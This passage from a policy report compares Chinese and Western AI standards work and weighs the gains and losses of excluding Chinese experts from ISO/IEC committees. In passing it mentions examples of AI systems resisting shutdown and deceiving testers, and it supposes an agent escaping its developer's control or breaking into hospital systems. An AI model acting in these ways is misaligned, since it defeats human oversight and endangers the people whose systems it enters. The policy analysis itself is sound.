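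The United States also adopted ISO/IEC's text as an identical national standard, INCITS's *Information Technology* (2024), and European standards bodies adopted it in 2026. Auditors in Hangzhou and Seattle can therefore work through the same clauses, including the list of 38 controls.

This is the clearest case of the third step of convergence, a shared management process. The two countries have formally issued the same text. The case also shows that Chinese authorities will accept an AI standard without adding a list of forbidden political content.

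They had little reason to object, however, because each organisation sets its own objectives under the standard. TC28, the parent of the SC 42 mirror, put the standard forward. Providers can meet TC260's requirements for generative AI services without following it, so a Chinese company can file a chatbot without a certificate. Two auditors working from an identical text also may not be equally strict.

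### What the figure of 78 counts

At the same press conference in November 2026, the regulator said China had led 78 international AI standards. The Chinese report by 王 (2026), in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*, makes clear that the figure covers standards whose development China leads, so it includes unfinished work. They fall into two groups:

- 29 are foundational standards, on subjects such as data governance, how people interact with AI, and trustworthiness.
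- 49 apply AI to particular industries, such as manufacturing and city management.

China's claims about its international standards work extend well beyond SC 42. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) mentions a smart-city project with experts from 16 countries, a published standard on predicting when industrial machines will fail, and standards on managing water supplies. This work is useful, but it is little evidence of whether China and the West agree on the risks of chatbots.

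The total cannot be confirmed from ISO's pages, because ISO does not publish a list of which country led each standard. On its SC 42 page, ISO credits the subcommittee with 59 standards that contribute to the UN's development goals. The 29 standards are not necessarily a subset of those 59, since some may belong to other committees and the two counts may treat drafts differently. ISO's records do confirm that individual projects exist, such as TS 25568.

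Other Chinese figures are easy to confuse with the 78. The regulator is having 78 *national* standards translated into 12 languages, but the matching number appears to be a coincidence. In August the industry ministry counted nearly 200 key AI standards, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), but those are domestic standards.

The regulator told state television, in a report carried by 央广网, that China had nearly 400 experts registered in ISO and IEC work on AI, and 155 registrations in SC 42, covering every working group. The Chinese term for the second figure refers to places in working groups rather than people, so an engineer in three groups may be counted three times. At most 155 of the experts can be in SC 42, so well over half of the 400 work outside SC 42.

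Even so, a seat in every working group puts Chinese experts in a strong position, because they see every draft early and can object before the wording is settled. In the final vote, China's vote has the same weight as Ireland's.

### A shared limit for self-driving cars

In September 2026 the state broadcaster China Radio International reported that Chinese and American experts are to jointly lead a more ambitious project, an international standard on the safety of AI in cars, with help from Germany, France, Japan and other countries (*China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, 2026).

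CRI says that SAC approved the start of the project. SAC can approve China's part in it, but an international project also needs the agreement of other countries. CRI's report gives no ISO number that could be used to verify the project. The project most likely belongs to the ISO subcommittee for electronics in road vehicles, which has a formal link with SC 42.

Existing international standards offer principles for AI in cars, but Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, wants the new one to contain numbers. Li cited a failure rate of no more than one incident per 10,000 hours of automated driving, which engineers would then divide among the AI's parts.

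A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each on the road for ten hours a day, drives 10,000 hours a day, so the limit would allow the fleet one failure daily. If the engineers split the allowance equally between the perception system and the route-planning system, each could fail once in 20,000 hours. One failure a day would be dreadful if every failure caused a crash, but acceptable if a backup system nearly always brought the car to a safe stop. The planned standard also covers backup systems and ways for the AI to diagnose its own faults, so the definition of "incident" will matter as much as the numerical limit.

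If both countries' experts accept such a figure, they will have reached the fifth step of convergence, a shared limit, for one kind of product. Cars are a good place to try because no government has a political interest in cars failing to detect pedestrians. But the project has only begun, and the figure could change or be dropped.

### Foreign companies inside TC260

Foreign-owned companies also take part in TC260's work. In spring 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI security under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The group has 89 member organisations, and SESEC names five that are foreign-owned: the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm's office equipment business.

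At its first meeting, the group discussed eight proposals for new standards, five standards already in progress and two translation projects. Members could learn about planned standards and argue about them before the public saw a draft. This is valuable to a company such as Microsoft, which would otherwise have to redesign a product after the rules were final. China's Foreign Investment Law also promises foreign-owned companies an equal part in setting standards.

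Their power has clear limits:

- The seat belongs to a subsidiary registered in China, so neither the parent company nor an American agency such as NIST is a member.
- SESEC does not report whether the foreign members vote. If every member had one vote, the five named companies would have less than 6% of the total.
- The group only drafts, and the cyberspace regulator can propose standards itself, as it did for agents.
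- American companies also have to respect US export rules when they share technology.

Foreign companies can comment and help with drafting, but they cannot stop a text the regulator wants. They also represent their own commercial interests. Microsoft's presence shows that the company wants to sell in China, but it is weak evidence that Americans in general approve of TC260's work.

Some Western standards experts contribute less formally. A Chinese report on AI standards written for the China-based World Internet Conference (呼, 杨 and colleagues, 2025) lists Chris Brown of BSI and Xu Bin of the EU's standards project in China as contributors, alongside staff from Huawei and the security company 360.

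TC260 also created a study group on international cybersecurity standards in spring 2026, chaired by Lin Ning, a researcher at CESI. The group follows work abroad, compares international standards with Chinese ones and helps prepare Chinese proposals. Its comparisons could become an official Chinese crosswalk, with the advantage that TC260 can change the Chinese standards.

### Borrowing and parallel invention

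When two texts say similar things, one side may have copied the other, both may have used a common source, or both may have noticed the same problem. A formal adoption such as GB/T 45081 shows where the text came from. Otherwise, the best evidence of a connection is an odd phrase in both texts that two people would be unlikely to write independently.

ISO's outline of the generative AI guideline, which the working group circulated on 26 June 2024, shares wording with NIST's Generative AI Profile. One clause warns of "emotional entanglement between humans and GAI systems". The outline spells out "generative AI" everywhere else and omits "GAI" from its list of abbreviations. NIST's profile uses "GAI" throughout and also warns of emotional entanglement. Another passage in the outline mentions AI that finds vulnerabilities in systems "(hardware, software, data)" and writes code to exploit them.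 NIST's profile has the same three words in brackets. NIST had published a draft for comment eight weeks before the date on the outline, so the drafters very probably copied from it. The outline's bibliography lists ten ISO and IEC documents and nothing from NIST.

SAC's form for the project, dated three weeks before NIST's draft, already names hallucination, over-reliance, copyright and CBRN knowledge as risks. Somebody may have updated the form without changing the date. If not, the Chinese proposers chose much the same risks independently of NIST's draft, probably because everyone was reading the same research, and the group took NIST's wording later. The form also uses the Western term CBRN, which covers radiological weapons, although TC260 left them out of its own framework five months later.

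Some of the outline's phrasing also sounds Chinese. Under accuracy, it calls for content to "align with mainstream social values and objective laws". "Objective laws" is a common English translation of a Chinese expression for the way nature and society work, so it probably does not mean statutes. "Mainstream social values" resembles the "mainstream perception" in TC260's generative AI standard. Most Western readers would not consider a statement inaccurate because it is unpopular.

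An American or European expert who dislikes the phrase can ask the working group to delete it. ISO and IEC send committee drafts to national bodies and do not generally publish them, so outsiders may not learn whether the phrase was kept until the final text appears. It is also unclear who wrote each passage. The outline came from a small group planning the working group's future projects, and an Irish or American member could have copied in NIST's words as easily as a Chinese member.

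A proposed TC260 standard on protecting AI users' personal information cites the EU's data protection law and AI Act, the NIST AI RMF and an ISO/IEC privacy standard as frameworks it aligns with, SESEC reports. It would let users look up and export their data, as EU law does, but Chinese law has given people similar rights since 2021, so the drafters may have drawn on that instead. The proposal's four-click opt-out from training clearly comes from TC260's own generative AI standard.

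Chinese work has also reached Europe, though the evidence for this is thinner. Fan Kefeng, a deputy head of CESI, said in November 2026 that EU bodies had adopted a Chinese-led standard on data quality, ISO/IEC 5259-4, as an important reference for checking whether AI complies with the rules. Fan does not name the bodies, and Fan's institute has an obvious interest in the claim. The claim is still plausible, because European standards bodies have already adopted ISO/IEC 42001.

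If SC 42 keeps the passages that TS 25568 borrows from NIST, and China adopts the finished text as it adopted ISO/IEC 42001, a few of NIST's sentences will become part of a Chinese national standard.

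## What excluding Chinese experts would lose and what it would protect

Qing An, an Alibaba engineer, leads the international guideline on generative AI risks, and its outline contains some of NIST's wording. Excluding Chinese experts could end this kind of joint work, but "exclusion" can mean several policies with very different effects.

### Four kinds of exclusion

| Kind of exclusion | What it would do to the generative AI guideline |
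|---|---|
| Barring named companies | If Alibaba were one of them, SC 42 would lose the project's leader, but experts from Chinese universities could stay |
| Barring Chinese nationals | All of China's experts would go, and perhaps Chinese citizens who work for Microsoft or Siemens too |
| Refusing Chinese leadership | Chinese experts would still argue over the text, but somebody else would keep the draft |
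| Moving the work to a closed group | SC 42 could finish its guideline anyway, and the group would write a second one |

The United States has come close to barring one company, Huawei, from standards meetings. In 2019 it put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive certain American technology without a licence. A conversation can count as an export of technology, so the listing affected standards meetings even though it did not ban Huawei from them.

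No government appears to have barred Chinese nationals from ISO or IEC work. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, warn the US government against banning Chinese participation and report that American and European standards experts think a ban would probably be a "death knell" for the international system. These experts have spent years in that system and may overestimate how fragile it is, but few outsiders know it as well. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, accuse China of building its political preferences into AI governance, but they too want the United States to take part in international work and shape it.

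Countries could refuse Chinese leadership without a new law, since any participating country can vote against a Chinese project or argue for a different leader. But SESEC reports that when SC 42's parent committee met in Chengdu in November 2025, with American delegates present, China secured a new group on neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain) with a Chinese convenor.

Existing closed groups have mostly issued statements. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) describes several. In 2023 the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) published principles for standards on critical technologies, citing "our shared democratic values". The G7 wanted standards work to continue in existing bodies. The United States and the EU set up a mechanism for sharing information about standards, which critics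 described as an agreement to exchange emails when the parties thought it useful.

### Five years of repairs after the Huawei listing

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security listed Huawei on 16 May 2019, then spent five years trying to stop the listing from interfering with standards work:

- *May 2019.* Six days after the listing, the bureau issued a temporary licence that let American companies keep working on 5G standards alongside Huawei. It later extended the licence to August 2020.
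- *June 2020.* The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) let companies share certain technology with Huawei in standards organisations without a licence. The rule covered only Huawei and its affiliates, so the same remark could still break the law if somebody from another listed company was in the room.
- *September 2022.* The bureau extended the permission to other listed organisations. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Levels Playing Field to Support U.S. Stakeholder Participation* (2022) said that it applied to everyone on the list, and the law firm Gesmer Updegrove thought the way was now clear for most standards bodies to admit any listed company. But the permission did not cover organisations listed under certain other provisions, and the bureau had added more than 400 of those since June 2020.
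- *July 2024.* The bureau took qualifying standards discussions out of the export rules altogether, whoever was listening. The technology had to be low-level or concern certain uses of cryptography, and the standard had to be public or intended for publication.

Suppose an engineer from a US chip company wanted to explain at a standards meeting in 2021 why a proposed feature would drain phone batteries. The 2020 rule might have protected her if Huawei was the only listed company present. But standards bodies often did not know where participants worked, so she could not have been sure that no other listed company was there, and her lawyer's safest advice would have been to say nothing or not attend.

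Many American companies did much the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its 2024 rule, *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, that these companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and that those bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet. One organisation expected its legal department to forbid it to attend any meeting where listed companies might be present. The bureau concluded that giving up American leadership in standards threatened national security far more than letting listed companies hear about low-level technology.

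This is good evidence because the bureau administers the export controls and had little reason to exaggerate their side effects. But the bureau relied heavily on comments from companies and standards organisations, which generally want fewer restrictions, and it did not count the meetings that Americans missed. The listing is also better evidence about the effects of unclear law than about the effects of deliberate exclusion. A short, clear ban on one company might have scared off fewer Americans.

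Still, Huawei could keep attending while its American competitors said little, which was the opposite of what the US government wanted. Listing Alibaba could cause a similar problem in SC 42, although the bureau designed the 2024 exemption to prevent it.

### IEEE's eleven-day restriction

IEEE, an American association of engineers that publishes journals and standards, also reacted to the Huawei listing. On 22 May 2019, the day the bureau issued its licence for 5G work, IEEE stopped Huawei's staff from taking part in "certain aspects" of reviewing and editing papers (Harris, 2019, *IEEE lifts ban on Huawei researchers*). Reviewers read unpublished work, so IEEE presumably feared that sending Huawei a manuscript would count as an export.

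Chinese scientists protested, and the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June. The US government had told it that export controls did not apply to its publishing, according to South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*.

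IEEE's new guidance (2019) allowed Huawei's staff to review papers, speak at open conferences and vote in leadership meetings. They could also join technical email lists that were open or had a public archive.

The China Computer Federation's reaction shows how quickly Chinese organisations can retaliate. The episode is weaker evidence about standards, because IEEE's restriction applied to journals and ended before anyone could see whether Chinese engineers would leave its standards groups. The restriction may also have been a simple legal mistake that IEEE corrected once the government replied.

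IEEE's guidance relied on openness. The law allowed Huawei's staff to receive technical information at a conference because any interested member of the public could attend. Openness works well for ordinary standards but is awkward for AI safety, where experts may need to discuss tests that should not be made public.

### What Chinese experts could contribute

The case against exclusion depends on four claims:

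1. Chinese experts know useful things about managing AI risks that others do not.
2. That knowledge enters a standard when they help to write it.
3. No other channel would supply it as well.
4. Losing it would do more harm than exclusion would prevent.

If Chinese experts know something that others don't, it most likely comes from large-scale testing. If even half of the 700-odd models that Chinese providers had registered by the end of 2025 went through TC260's recommended test, people and software each judged at least 350,000 answers. Somebody in China could therefore work out how often human and software judges disagree, and how soon a question bank stops being useful because developers have trained on it. No Western government appears to have run a compulsory test of chatbots on this scale.

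Much of this experience concerns political content, which a Canadian regulator does not need. But updating a question bank is much the same job whether the questions are about politics or medicines.

Experience with open models is a weaker example of what excluding Chinese experts would lose. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so they have had to deal with people who remove the safeguards. Foreigners can study this problem by downloading the same models, but they can't download the developers' records of what customers reported and which fixes worked.

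Excluding Chinese experts could also reduce the reporting of security flaws. One organisation that commented on the American export rules warned that companies listed under them, many of them very large, might withhold the vulnerabilities they discovered if standards bodies shut them out. If Alibaba's engineers found a backdoor in a popular software library, for example, hospitals in both the United States and China would want to know about it.

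Western experts know more about some other risks. TC260's examples of AI resisting shutdown and deceiving testers could all have come from Western research. China might therefore lose more safety knowledge than the West would from a complete separation. Even Americans who welcomed that loss could be harmed by it, because a Chinese agent that escaped its developer's control could break into American systems too.

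It is less certain that joint drafting passes on such knowledge. Sheehan and Feldgoise say that the people who write early drafts often have an outsized influence on the final standard. But the clearest borrowing in the outline of the generative AI guideline came from NIST's text, which was publicly available. A Chinese expert might also need permission to discuss filing results. American standards professionals told Sheehan and Feldgoise that some Chinese participants submit good proposals and others submit weak ones that the group soon dismisses.

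SC 42 could find out whether Chinese experts would share data that others lack by starting a project on testing chatbots and inviting each country to contribute anonymous failure rates.

### Early notice, Chinese uptake and trade rules

Joint work has other advantages that do not depend on special knowledge, such as early notice of Chinese rules. CESI, the institute that runs the secretariats of both TC260 and China's SC 42 committee, held a symposium in spring 2026 with Huawei, Alibaba, Xiaomi and other companies. SESEC (2026) reports that Huawei briefed the other participants on SC 42's work and that Chinese companies expanding abroad struggled to align with international standards. A foreign expert who knows the participants may hear about a planned Chinese rule months before anyone translates the draft.

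Chinese uptake of international standards is easier to demonstrate. China issued ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard within a year. In 2025 its SC 42 committee planned to prioritize adopting suitable international standards, and also to turn more Chinese standards into international ones, according to SESEC (2025). Chinese exporters might follow a closed group's standard to sell abroad, as they follow European law. But the Chinese government would have much less reason to adopt a text as a national standard if its experts had no part in writing it.

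World trade rules are another reason to keep the work open. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade generally requires governments to base their product rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. This makes it harder for a country to invent a standard that favours its own companies. Under the agreement, an international body must be open to all WTO members. A closed group would not qualify, so an American company could not cite the group's standard against a conflicting Chinese rule.

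This advantage has limits. The agreement covers goods, not services, so it would help a carmaker more than a chatbot provider. Governments can also depart from an international standard for reasons such as national security.

China can exploit the agreement too. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, as weak and open to geopolitical influence. China can get a domestic standard adopted there, then require everyone in the Chinese market to follow the "international" version. If Western countries left SC 42 for a closed group, China would gain influence over another body that issues international standards.

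### Other ways to learn from China

Translations are the cheapest substitute for joint drafting. CSET's translation of GB/T 45654-2025 is free to read, and its note explains what changed since the draft. The American standards body ANSI (2025) translated China's action plan on AI governance, but readers need a member login. A lawyer can find the pass mark in a translation, but a translation doesn't explain why the drafters chose 90% instead of 95% or give anyone a chance to object.

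European institutions pay SESEC to gather information about Chinese standards, improve contacts with officials and carry out what it calls "technical lobbying", in addition to its translation work. SESEC described TC260's planned standard for humanlike companions about a year before its expected approval. This work depends on cooperation between European and Chinese standards bodies, which might not survive if Europe expelled China's experts from joint projects.

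Experts can also talk without drafting anything, as people from Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution did in Munich in February 2026. Because nobody has to vote on the result, they can speak more freely, but they can also leave with different ideas of what "loss of control" means.

The American and Chinese governments have also begun talking, and in September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November. On 17 November the governments still had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI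 Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the two sides to notify each other promptly of serious incidents. The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents count or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

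The channel cannot replace joint standards, but joint standards could make it work better. If an American AI agent broke into a Shanghai hospital's computers during a test, an official in Washington would have to decide whether to report it, and an official in Beijing would have to understand the report the same way. Standards committees are used to writing definitions that people in different countries can apply.

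If Western countries excluded Chinese experts, China could also put more effort into its own venues. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that the World AI Cooperation Organization would represent China and its allies internationally while the CAC kept its own rules at home. The World Internet Conference, another body based in China, already has a programme on international standards for responsible AI. Its co-leaders are John Higgins and Wei Kai, who works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank (World Internet Conference, 2026).

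So far China has used its own venues alongside ISO and IEC, which its 2025 action plan endorses. If it relied only on its own, countries that buy Chinese models might follow it there, and Western experts would have less chance to object to the standards written there.

### What exclusion would protect

The case for exclusion starts with state-directed voting. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese participants at two telecom meetings had been ordered to vote for Huawei's proposal. Sheehan and Feldgoise call this a blatant violation of the rules but think it is rare. Of the 15 private American organisations whose submissions to NIST they examined, one described undue Chinese influence and two more said the concern existed. Some organisations may have kept quiet for fear of trouble in China. The submissions also date from 2021, before SC 42 had published its main standards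 on managing AI.

The United States Studies Centre found in 2024 that China had become the most active participant in ISO and IEC. It saw no sign that China had captured either body, but thought this could happen later. It also found that European countries had more influence than their level of innovation would suggest.

Directed voting matters less in SC 42, where each country has one vote. A group of experts under orders could do more harm in a working group, where people settle the wording by discussion. If ten Chinese experts raise the same objection, the convenor may mistake it for a general view. But the convenor can check this without removing anyone, by asking how many countries share the objection.

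Political norms are a more serious concern because they can enter a text without anyone breaking the rules. DigiChina's *Chinese Involvement in International Technical Standards* gives the example of New IP, which Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed to the ITU as a redesign of the internet. Critics thought it would push the internet towards state control.

AI tests could raise the same problem. Wong and Fedasiuk note that CAICT's AI safety benchmark includes territorial sovereignty and historical issues under "content safety". If an international test copied that category, an American model that discussed Taiwan freely might score badly when tested in Nairobi. The phrase "mainstream social values" has already appeared in the outline of SC 42's generative AI guideline.

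However, experts have to take part in the drafting to get such a phrase deleted. The contributor to DigiChina's forum who objects to New IP also opposes excluding China, and recommends that everyone else participate more. A group that excluded Chinese experts could keep political content out of its own standard, but it would have no say over what SC 42 or a Chinese-led body published.

Joint work could also help the Chinese police. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the 2024 document on which TC260 based GB/T 45654-2025, as did Alibaba Cloud. A good method for spotting users who keep asking how to make bombs would also work for spotting users who keep asking about Tiananmen. Western experts could therefore reasonably refuse to work on monitoring users. The objection is much weaker for a joint test of whether an AI agent stops when told to.

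Supporters of exclusion also worry that Chinese companies would learn sensitive methods. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. They said the companies sent American models millions of requests, using proxies and shared subscriptions to get around restrictions. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

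Alibaba is therefore an awkward partner. It has helped write safety rules in China and leads an SC 42 project, while the US government accuses it of taking American companies' work. If the accusation is right, it also weakens the claim that these companies have special knowledge, at least about training models. They would still know how their models behaved after release and what it took to get through the filing.

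But the agencies say the companies did this by querying the models, so keeping Alibaba out of SC 42 would not have stopped the requests. SC 42 publishes its standards, and Alibaba can buy a copy. Exclusion protects only what people say during drafting and leave out of the final text.

Some of that is worth protecting. The agencies report that the companies can detect when an American developer is defending against distillation. An American expert who described the newest defences to an SC 42 working group would help the companies get around them.

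A closed group would also avoid some delay. Sheehan and Feldgoise say that an ordinary standard can take from 18 months to three years or longer. The Chinese government pays companies for each proposal they submit to international bodies, which has produced many poor ones that other participants have to read and reject. The generative AI guideline is already behind schedule, and developers will probably have replaced today's models by the time SC 42 finishes it.

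China's participation only partly explains why agreement is slow. More than 30 countries would need a long time to agree on a text even without China. A group of five could work faster mainly because it had left out all the other countries, and most of those have not been accused of any wrongdoing.

### Sharing the procedure and keeping the questions

Many of these dangers come from particular information, so governments could restrict that information and let Chinese experts stay. The United States Studies Centre recommends giving technical experts clearer instructions on what they may discuss about technologies with both civilian and military uses. The 2024 export rule already works a little like this, since it lets people share low-level technology for standards work but does not extend that permission to more sensitive technology. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow,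 has said cooperation between the two governments might start with technical information that reveals no sensitive details.

For AI standards, the division might look like this:

| Material | Who would see it |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary, including the definition of a serious incident | Everybody |
| Test procedures: sample sizes, languages, scoring and margins of error | Everybody |
| Harmless practice questions | The laboratories on both sides |
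| Questions about weapons, and the models' answers | Only the laboratory that wrote them |
| Defences against distillation | The companies that need them and evaluators they trust |

Suppose laboratories in Shanghai and London want to measure whether a model helps a beginner grow a dangerous virus. They could agree to recruit 60 people with no training in biology, give half of them the model and the other half an ordinary search engine, and have experts mark the results without knowing who used which.

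The London and Shanghai laboratories would first practise on a harmless task, such as growing baker's yeast. If London's markers found that the model had helped a great deal and Shanghai's found that it had barely helped, the laboratories would know that their marking differed. Once their results agreed, each laboratory could run the dangerous version separately and publish only its conclusion.

Neither laboratory could check that the other's secret questions were hard enough. Each could publish a digital fingerprint of its questions before the test to prove later that nobody had changed them, but the fingerprint wouldn't show how hard they were. Both governments might accept a neutral laboratory as a checker, perhaps in Singapore, but they would have to trust it with very dangerous questions.

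The law could also be an obstacle. The 2024 exemption covers work on standards that are public or intended for publication. The procedure would qualify if its technology were low-level enough, but a confidential exchange of test material with a listed company might not qualify.

Refusing Chinese leadership of selected projects is another partial measure. Western countries worried about political wording could ask for joint leaders, as China says it has arranged with the United States for AI in cars. This would lose less than barring Chinese experts altogether, though someone would have to take on the extra work.

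All of these designs need firm boundaries. If a government told its experts only to avoid "sensitive" subjects, cautious lawyers would probably keep them away from anything to do with China, as happened after 2019. An engineer can follow a specific instruction, such as "Do not describe how we detect distillation," without consulting a lawyer.
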